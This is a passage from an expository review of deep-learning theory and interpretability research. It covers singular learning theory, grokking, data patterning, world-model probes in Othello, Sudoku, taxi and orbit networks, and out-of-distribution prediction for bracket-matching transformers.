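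For Bayesian learning, the theory also includes a proven link between a measure of simplicity and generalisation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected generalisation error as $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the whole model and $n$ is the number of training examples. A coefficient of 50 and 10,000 examples would give an expected error of 0.005. Muta and Imaizumi note that the corresponding relationship for the local coefficient of a trained network has so far rested on experiments, and they prove bounds that explain part of it.

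The result is also about in-distribution error. Nested and Equal-count both have zero loss on every string from the training source, so the result doesn't distinguish them by error. The free energy can indicate which rule has higher posterior probability, but the rule with the lower LLC may not be the one the designer wanted.

### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches, or a variant of it, because Bayesian updating would require far too much computation. Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that it is a hypothesis that SGD ends up where the posterior is concentrated.

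One argument that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior starts from the noise in its small batches. A procedure called Langevin dynamics adds random noise to gradient descent and, if run for long enough, samples from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow the same kind of equation if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, which is a demanding condition. With a constant learning rate, SGD bounces around an optimum, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune it so that its positions approximate a posterior. But this result describes movement around one optimum, so it doesn't explain why training reaches that optimum rather than a distant one.

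The most direct evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which estimated how often repeated training runs ended at each function that fits the data and compared those frequencies with the functions' posterior probabilities. The two correlated well, and the few functions with high posterior probability were also the ones SGD reached most often. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main reason training favours some functions over others, although the choice of optimiser has smaller effects.

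There are also reasons for doubt. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect local search methods such as SGD to prefer singular solutions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas a sampler with any noise eventually escapes. The posterior may therefore favour a solution that a real training run never reaches. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose basing a theory on the dynamics of training instead.

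### Grokking as a move between basins

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply the theory to delayed generalisation. A basin is a region of parameter space around a solution. In their account, a network first enters a memorising basin with a high local learning coefficient (LLC) and later moves to a generalising basin with a lower one. Training loss is close to zero in both, so the posterior gives more probability to the basin with the lower LLC. The theory doesn't predict when the network will move, which depends on the optimiser.

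To follow the LLC during training, they used a standard estimator,

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big),$$

which averages the loss over settings $w$ that a Langevin sampler draws near the trained ones. The number $\beta$ controls how far the draws spread. In a quadratic valley, each well-constrained direction adds about 1/2 to the estimate.

One study trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After training accuracy levelled off, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs increased sharply. The estimate uses only training data.

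Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC, but these don't show that the generalising basin has the lower value. For this network, the formula for the memorising solution gives at most 27,136, while the generic formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first treats the first layer's weights as fixed and the second lets both layers vary. A generalising solution that uses fewer distinct neurons would also have a lower LLC than the generic formula gives. The evidence for a move to a simpler basin is therefore the measured fall in the LLC.

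The final LLC also grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalised. A wider network's higher LLC therefore doesn't mean that the network generalises worse. The experiment also doesn't rule out the circuit-efficiency explanation, since the networks had some weight decay and their weights may have shrunk at the same time.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

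If the posterior determines which structures form, changing the data should change those structures predictably. Wang and Murfet test this with susceptibilities, which measure how an internal property of a network responds to a small change in its training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field.

The internal property is the posterior average of some quantity $\phi(w)$. For an attention head, $\phi$ can be the rise in loss when only that head's weights change. If $\ell_x$ is the loss on example $x$ and $L$ the average loss over the data, the susceptibility to $x$ is

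$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(w),\; \ell_x(w)-L(w)\big).$$

The minus sign is there because giving $x$ more weight makes parameter settings with a high loss on $x$ less probable. This lowers the average of any quantity that tends to be high at those settings. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data by sampling around one trained network, without training another.

For small changes, the relation is linear. Let $dh$ list the changes in the weights of different kinds of training data, $d\mu$ the resulting changes in internal properties, and $\chi$ the table of susceptibilities. Then

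$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target, if any change can. Wang and Murfet call this inverse problem "patterning".

Suppose adding one unit of type A strings raises the LLC of Nested by 3 and that of Equal-count by 1, while adding one unit of type B strings raises them by 1 and 3. To favour Nested, we could lower its LLC by 1 and raise Equal-count's by 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the units of each type we add, we need $3a+b=-1$ and $a+3b=1$. This gives $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.5$, so we would remove half a unit of type A and add half a unit of type B.

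Wang and Murfet first applied patterning to induction heads. Their model was a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They measured each token's susceptibilities for all 16 heads and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second pattern linked repeated word sequences to the induction circuit. They then trained new models in which the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss, with four models for each setting.

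With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Higher weights made them form earlier and match patterns more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a weight of 4 often had three. A weight of 0 also had side effects, changing how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. The result is not very surprising, because training does little to encourage a circuit when the tokens it would help predict don't count. Someone who already knew about induction heads could have chosen many of the same tokens by hand.

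The bracket experiment is a harder test, because both rules classify every training string correctly. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks and found two types of string that affected the LLCs of Nested and Equal-count differently. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their running balance is below zero more often than above it. Both rules reject these strings. The team made more of each type, measured the effect on the LLCs of 15 existing networks, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. In the table, OOD accuracy is accuracy on equal-count strings that are not properly nested, so Nested scores 1 and Equal-count scores 0.

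| Strings added | Example | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean OOD accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | `(())))` | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | `)))(` | Raise it for Equal-count | Fell for both, but more for Nested | 0.497 |

Adding almost-nested strings worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned Equal-count. Adding almost-equal strings shifted the networks towards Nested as intended, but the LLCs did not change as predicted, so this result is weaker support for patterning. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the linear approximation. In both cases, training moved towards the rule whose relative LLC had fallen, which supports the hypothesis that SGD follows the posterior.

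The results on the original data fit a literal version of the hypothesis less well, because some networks learned one rule and some the other. Suppose the split is 70 to 30. With 1,000,000 examples, an LLC difference of only about 0.06 would produce those odds if we ignore the smaller terms, while a difference of 2 would leave almost no networks learning the disfavoured rule. The two LLCs could happen to be almost equal, but it seems more likely that many runs stay in whichever basin they enter first, and that changing the LLCs changes how often runs enter each basin.

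### Does the theory add to ordinary curvature?

Researchers had tools for measuring the shape of the loss long before anyone estimated an LLC. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Its rank is the number of curved directions, and its trace is their total curvature. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at a local minimum of the expected loss,

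$$\mathrm{rank}(\text{Hessian}) \le 2\lambda.$$

For the loss $(u+v)^2$, the rank of the Hessian equals $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). For $u^2+v^4$, the rank is 1 but $2\lambda$ is 1.5, because the Hessian is zero in the $v$ direction, where the loss rises as the fourth power. The LLC therefore gives information beyond the rank only when the loss has such directions.

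Unlike the LLC, the Hessian trace depends on the scale of the loss. Changing the loss from $u^2$ to $100u^2$ multiplies the trace by 100 but leaves the LLC at 1/2. In Cullen and colleagues' experiment, the trace rose and fell with the LLC until the networks had generalised, so it was about as informative as the LLC during the transition. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace rose, as one would expect if the data constrained fewer directions but did so more steeply.

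Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared these measures in a real language model, Pythia-1B. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings with several types of bracket. They first used interventions, without measuring the loss's shape, to find a circuit of 26 components that encodes the brackets, tracks which ones are open and selects the matching one. Removing the information about open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it at 58.4–62.6%.

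They then examined all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 training checkpoints. For each component, they calculated a Fisher matrix, which describes how quickly the model's predictions change with that component's parameters. They compared the matrix's trace, a measure of ordinary curvature, with the component's causal effect, meaning how much the predictions changed when they set its output to zero.

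Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in its causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But most of this reflected a trend across the whole model, since comparing each component's trace with the typical causal effect of all components gave 0.50. The trace can therefore show that the model is changing, but it is much less useful for finding the component responsible.

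Two other measures were more specific. The first is how sharply the predictions change when a component's whole output is scaled up or down slightly. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect, but that isn't very informative, because scaling an output down is a mild form of removing it. The second is the number of directions in which a component's parameters are tightly constrained, which is closer to what the LLC measures. Its correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components gained influence along directions that the data already constrained, so their curvature grew but the number of constrained directions did not.

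In the test, the part of the theory that goes beyond curvature was of little use. When the sampled parameters stayed close enough to the trained network that its predictions barely changed, fourth-order effects altered the count by only about 0.03% at one typical setting. The standard LLC sampler moved weights by several times their size and changed the model's predictions, so its estimates at this scale may partly reflect the loss far from the trained network. Higher-order terms carried some information about pairs of components that interact, but the correlations were weak, at 0.14–0.16 against 0.05 for control pairs.

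For a network like Pythia-1B, curvature seems to capture most of what the LLC can currently measure about individual components. The theory still gives a reason to distinguish how many directions are constrained from how steep they are, and it connects that number to the posterior, which the trace alone does not do. The test covers one model and one artificial task, and even its simplest result may not hold for ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between components' estimated LLCs and their causal effects was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural contexts.

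## Do networks learn models of the world or collections of heuristics?

A compact rule and a long list of special cases can fit the same training data, and researchers can't tell which one a network uses from the shape of the loss around its solution. They have debated the question mostly in terms of world models, which are internal structures that mirror an environment's states and transitions and guide the network's outputs. The alternative is a collection of heuristics, narrow rules that each give the right output in some situations and together cover most of the training data. In a network that checks whether brackets are balanced, a running count of opening minus closing brackets would be a small world model, and "reject strings that start with a closing bracket" would be a heuristic.

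### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed many times.

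In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares a player can fill, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

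Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 25% wrong. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had performed poorly because of the labels used. Probes trained to classify squares on the Othello board as black, white or empty had reached only 75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

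A little algebra explains the gap. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$, is then

$$\text{colour} = m \cdot t.$$

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has the same sign as their product in all four cases. If the four cases are equally common, the best the probe can learn to do is guess the colour. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the rest would score about 76%, close to the measured figure.

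Both teams edited the network's activations to test whether it uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of their own probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Both teams then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board in 1,000 test positions, counting both missing and extra moves.

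| Intervention | Errors after changing a disc's owner | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Like Li and colleagues' earlier edits, the method also works for boards that no legal game can reach. A list of correlations between move sequences and next moves would have no entry for such a board, so this result is the best evidence that Othello-GPT computes legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

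### Rules that read the board

If the network works out the board and then the legal moves, as Nanda and colleagues propose, the whole board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. They found that the order was often reversed from about the middle of the game onwards. They suspect that simpler circuits are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network still used that representation.

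Critics have described Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics. In 2024, Lin and colleagues identified a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron's activation. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, in this case about the position, with at most four questions on any path. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

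To test the trees causally, Singh and colleagues picked two three-square patterns for each move, each of which makes the move legal, and set the neurons that respond to the first pattern to zero. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions with the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But the move usually remained among the network's top predictions, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute.

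The decision trees use the state of the squares as input. Trees given the board as read by probes did about as well as trees given the true board. Many of this network's heuristics therefore seem to operate on its internal representation of the board, either updating it or reading legal moves from it. Separate neurons handle particular patterns on particular squares, which is evidence against a single general procedure for finding trapped lines but not against an internal representation of the board.

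### Other networks and other games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 2.8–6.2%. On games from human championships, where training data were scarcer, the two-move error rates were 21.9–37.2%.

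Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align different models' features, which they regard as stronger evidence for a shared world model than probes provide. This is open to doubt because the features came from the last layer, where models that make the same predictions would probably have similar features whatever their earlier layers did.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on both ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal next to any disc of the player's own colour. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello changed a network's predictions in the variant nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant. This suggests that the network represents the board in much the same way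 for both games.

A third version kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. In a network trained on both vocabularies, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. The best possible rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues then fed the network a game in the ordinary vocabulary and rotated its activations partway through. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted almost perfectly in the scrambled vocabulary. The board representation is therefore largely independent of which tokens name the squares, as one would expect of a learned concept.

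*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) found a world model organised by rows, columns and boxes, rather than square by square as Othello might suggest. The transformer was trained on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles and solved 97.5% of new ones. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or 3×3 box were perfect in the middle layers.

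The rules of Sudoku make this arrangement convenient. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box. If $p_r$, $p_c$ and $p_b$ equal 1 when the digit is present in each and 0 when it is absent, the condition is

$$p_r + p_c + p_b = 0,$$

which a linear readout can check. The same three numbers don't determine what a filled cell contains.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network uses these directions by changing them to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the row, column and box. Its top prediction changed in 99% of cases. Someone who had probed only for the contents of cells might have concluded that the network had a poor model of the puzzle. Both this result and Nanda and colleagues' result with "mine" and "yours" show that failing to find the expected variables is weak evidence that a network has no world model.

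### A map of Manhattan

The taxi network mentioned earlier raised a similar problem with behavioural evidence. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The most accurate network, trained on random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its outputs, the map was full of impossible roads. The network's performance also dropped sharply when they forced it away from its destination at three out of four turns. They concluded that it had not come close to recovering the true map.

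Beckmann and colleagues computed a direction in the same network's activations for each intersection by averaging the activations over visits to it and subtracting the overall average. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the held-out rides.

They tested whether the network uses these directions with what they call a teleportation edit. Take two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. With the taxi at $X$, the edit changes the activations $h$ at one layer to

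$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X,$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the two directions. If the network uses them to locate the taxi, it should now choose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, against 0% without an edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. Over a larger set, the edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94% of the intersections tested.

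A map must also show which intersections the streets connect. To test for this, the team inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal move and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the direction for the correct next intersection. Separate linear probes, tested at intersections they had not been trained on, recovered the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves.

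Beckmann and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane in the network's activations that encodes the compass direction of the goal. When they removed it, the share of long rides that reached their goal fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had no such effect. The network therefore has separate mechanisms for staying on the streets and for heading towards the goal.

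### Why a good map produced bad routes

The 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap and interfere, as features in superposition do. Beckmann and colleagues attribute most illegal moves to this interference, combined with a position signal that becomes too weak.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 509, roughly its healthy level. A neighbouring direction with a cosine similarity of 0.65 would have a strength of about 331 from the overlap alone, which leaves a gap of 178. If the signal drops to 360, the neighbour's strength falls to 234 and the gap shrinks to 126. Typical noise at that point was about 56, so a fluctuation a little over twice that size would make the wrong intersection the most active.

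Many such errors are harmless because the network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. A move chosen for the wrong intersection is therefore often legal at the right one, and the network can recover its position from the places it recently visited. Illegal moves become likely when the signal is even weaker and the network chooses a move for an intersection with different exits.

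The behavioural tests happened to produce weak signals. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their goal, while the rides used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such states made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the states in the team's own simulation of these rides, where they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

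To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction of the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. In the states just before an illegal move, removing the noise or strengthening the true signal also made illegal moves much less likely. Random edits of the same size had a much smaller effect.

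The original claim is partly right. The network's routes were unreliable, and routes are what a passenger would care about. The repair requires an experimenter who knows where the taxi is, and even then more than a quarter of detours fail. The conclusion that the network lacked a coherent map was wrong for the one trained on random walks, but the same tools found poor maps in networks trained on more efficient rides.

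| Training rides | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection recovered | Long rides without an illegal move | Successful detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The networks in the last two rows have the same size and architecture, so the data must account for most of the difference between them. Random walks enter and leave each intersection in many directions, whereas a network trained on shortest paths has less need to distinguish places it passes through in the same way. The shortest-path networks did learn to represent the direction of the goal, but their bad routes do seem to reflect a bad map. A different kind of probe might still find a better one, as happened with Othello.

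### Testing what a network learns next

Vafa and others have since proposed a test that doesn't depend on finding the right direction or on the network's ability to follow long routes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a network with a world model should use it when learning something new from little data. Their inductive-bias probe works as follows in the simplest case:

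1. Assign a label, 0 or 1, at random to every state of the environment, for example to every Othello board.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small number of sequences with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. Record its predictions on other sequences, and repeat the process with new random labels.

No single extrapolation is correct, because the labels are arbitrary. But two sequences that lead to the same board must have the same label. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two basic quantities are

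$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')].$$

The first measures whether the network treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and the second measures whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. A network that gives every sequence the same label scores perfectly on the first but fails the second. Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is perfect.

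A transformer trained on millions of Othello games to predict moves scored 0.703 for treating equivalent sequences alike and 0.624 for telling boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training therefore lowered the second score without improving the first. It also lowered the second score in the four other architectures tested, but usually raised the first.

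The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, and their outputs often contained mistakes but had exactly the right set of legal moves. This makes sense given the training objective, because a difference between boards helps predict the next move only if it changes which moves are legal.

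It is also close to what Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network, where 91% of intersections had directions closest to the average direction for intersections with the same legal moves. That network could still tell individual intersections apart. So a network can group states by legal moves and also have a detailed map, and the inductive-bias probe may detect only the grouping, which is perhaps the easiest thing for a small amount of fine-tuning to pick up. The probe's results don't contradict those from interventions, because interventions test what the network uses for the task it has learned, while the probe tests what it can readily use for another.

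### Planets without gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

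Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

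They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its other predictions were poor. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the predictions. For five samples of solar systems it produced five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

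which doesn't even depend on distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The network doesn't necessarily compute these formulas, because a search will return a formula for any set of predictions, even one with irregular errors. But the search never recovered the same formula twice, which suggests that the network wasn't applying one law everywhere.

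### Training choices that change the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices that Vafa and colleagues made in training. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and gave the network coordinates as tokens for these intervals rather than as numbers. Each interval began training with an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn from data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. In the released network, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't compute accurate distances or forces without accurate positions.

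In smaller experiments on a simple oscillation, the error in this spatial map followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of intervals. By this formula, ten times as many intervals would require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Giving the network continuous coordinates removes this problem, but small prediction errors then build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues countered this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every data size they tried.

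Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. The remaining choice was how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_i}{\lVert\mathbf r_i\rVert^3},$$

where $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $M$ the mass of the sun. The next position depends only on the current and previous ones. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit has another option, which is to fit an ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for both sets of quantities.

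| Positions the network can see | Best $R^2$ for the force | Best $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that saw more positions also predicted the orbit more accurately, so the better predictors were the ones that had learned Kepler's description rather than Newton's. With a long context, training did little to favour a representation of forces.

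This study shows that the tokens, noise and context affect which quantities a network encodes. Liu and colleagues used linear probes but did not repeat the fine-tuning test or intervene on the force directions, so the study doesn't show that the two-position network has the inductive bias the original lacked. Their data were also simpler. Every orbit had the same $GM$, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. If suns had different masses, two positions would determine the planet's speed but not how strongly the sun pulls on it, and the network would need at least a third position.

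The result also complicates the original contrast between a world model and heuristics. An ellipse with a few parameters gives a compact and accurate description of any orbit in the data. It fails only in cases that Kepler's laws don't cover, such as when a second star passes by. A network can therefore have a world model that differs from the one researchers were testing for.

### Arithmetic in language models

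Researchers also disagree about how language models do arithmetic. According to Vafa and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models solve maths problems with a bag of heuristics. Other researchers propose that the models use trigonometry, as small networks do for modular addition, or that they run several partial computations in parallel. Addition has no equivalent of the Othello board, whose squares an experimenter can edit one by one, and it is less obvious which internal variables a correct model of addition would contain.

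A network might solve 47 + 38 by combining two rules. One favours answers from 80 to 89 when the two numbers are near 47 and 38. The other favours answers that end in 5 when the last digits are 7 and 8. Neither rule performs addition, but only 85 satisfies both. A network with enough rules like these could answer every two-digit addition problem exactly.

The network could apply the second rule in two ways. It might store the last digit of the answer for each of the 100 pairs of digits, or it might place the ten digits on a circle and add their angles, as in modular addition. If it estimated the size of the answer alongside this circular calculation, the labels "heuristic", "trigonometry" and "parallel paths" would describe different parts of one mechanism.

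An ablation could help distinguish the possibilities. Removing one stored rule should harm only a narrow group of sums, such as those with last digits 7 and 8, whereas removing the circle should harm sums with every combination of last digits. Either kind of network could also add without an explicit variable for the carried 1, because the estimate of size determines the tens digit. That may be why searches for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B have found no convincing sign of one, although here too, failing to find a variable is weak evidence that it is absent.

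### Is the question well posed?

The case for heuristics rests on the idea that a world model should help with new problems. Scientists value Newton's laws because they apply to problems that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. A readable board or map inside a network doesn't meet that standard by itself. Researchers found these structures using labels taken from the true state, and the structures guide the task that the network trained on, which it was already known to do well. When Vafa and colleagues gave networks new tasks that depended on the same state, training on millions of games brought little benefit. One reason to expect this is that next-token prediction rewards a network for distinguishing states only when the difference affects later tokens.

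The case for world models rests on interventions. Editing one square of Othello-GPT's internal board makes the network output the legal moves for the edited board, even when no game could have produced that board. Moving the taxi's internal position to another intersection makes the taxi network output the correct move from there, for nearly every intersection in Manhattan. We would not expect rules that linked input sequences directly to outputs to produce these results. The taxi network also shows that a network can have a good model and still produce bad outputs because it fails to apply the model, so behavioural failures can't establish that the model is missing.

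A network can have a world model and still compute with heuristics. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, which is a world model, but it uses narrow heuristic rules to update the board and read moves from it. It is more useful to ask which variables a network tracks, over what range of inputs and for what task. The random-walk taxi network tracks intersections reliably on short rides and less reliably on long ones. The shortest-path networks track the direction of the goal but not most intersections. The orbit networks with a long context track ellipses rather than forces.

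The two sides still disagree about whether a network can reuse a structure from one task in others, and experiments could settle this. The random-walk taxi network would be a good test case. One could give random labels to Manhattan's intersections, fine-tune the network on a few hundred rides and see how it labels other rides. If the network can use its map for new tasks, it should give different routes to the same intersection the same label, and it should give two intersections with the same legal moves different labels about as often as any other pair. If it instead gives intersections the same label merely because they share the same legal moves, then its map is of little use beyond the task it was trained on.

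## Can a network's internals predict what it will do on unseen inputs?

The taxi network trained on random walks had a good map but still made illegal turns on long rides, so finding a representation isn't enough to know how a network will behave. A harder test is to examine a network only on familiar inputs and then predict its outputs on unfamiliar ones. Interventions, such as swapping a value between two runs, test what happens when an experimenter changes the network's activations rather than its inputs, so an explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

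Li and colleagues ran the second test on the bracket task. They tried to tell from a trained network's internals which rule it had learned, whereas Wang and Murfet's patterning altered the training data to change which rule such networks learn.

### Three groups of bracket networks

The 270 transformers had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three weight decay strengths (including zero). For each of the 18 combinations, the team trained 15 networks with different initial weights and data orders. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. The OOD test used 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting, so Nested again scores 100% and Equal-count 0%.

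Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of them had one layer. Twenty-eight scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers, but only three rejected every string. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical because the networks' answers form clusters. But only 53% of the networks settled below 20% or above 80% before training ended, so the clusters are not sharply separated.

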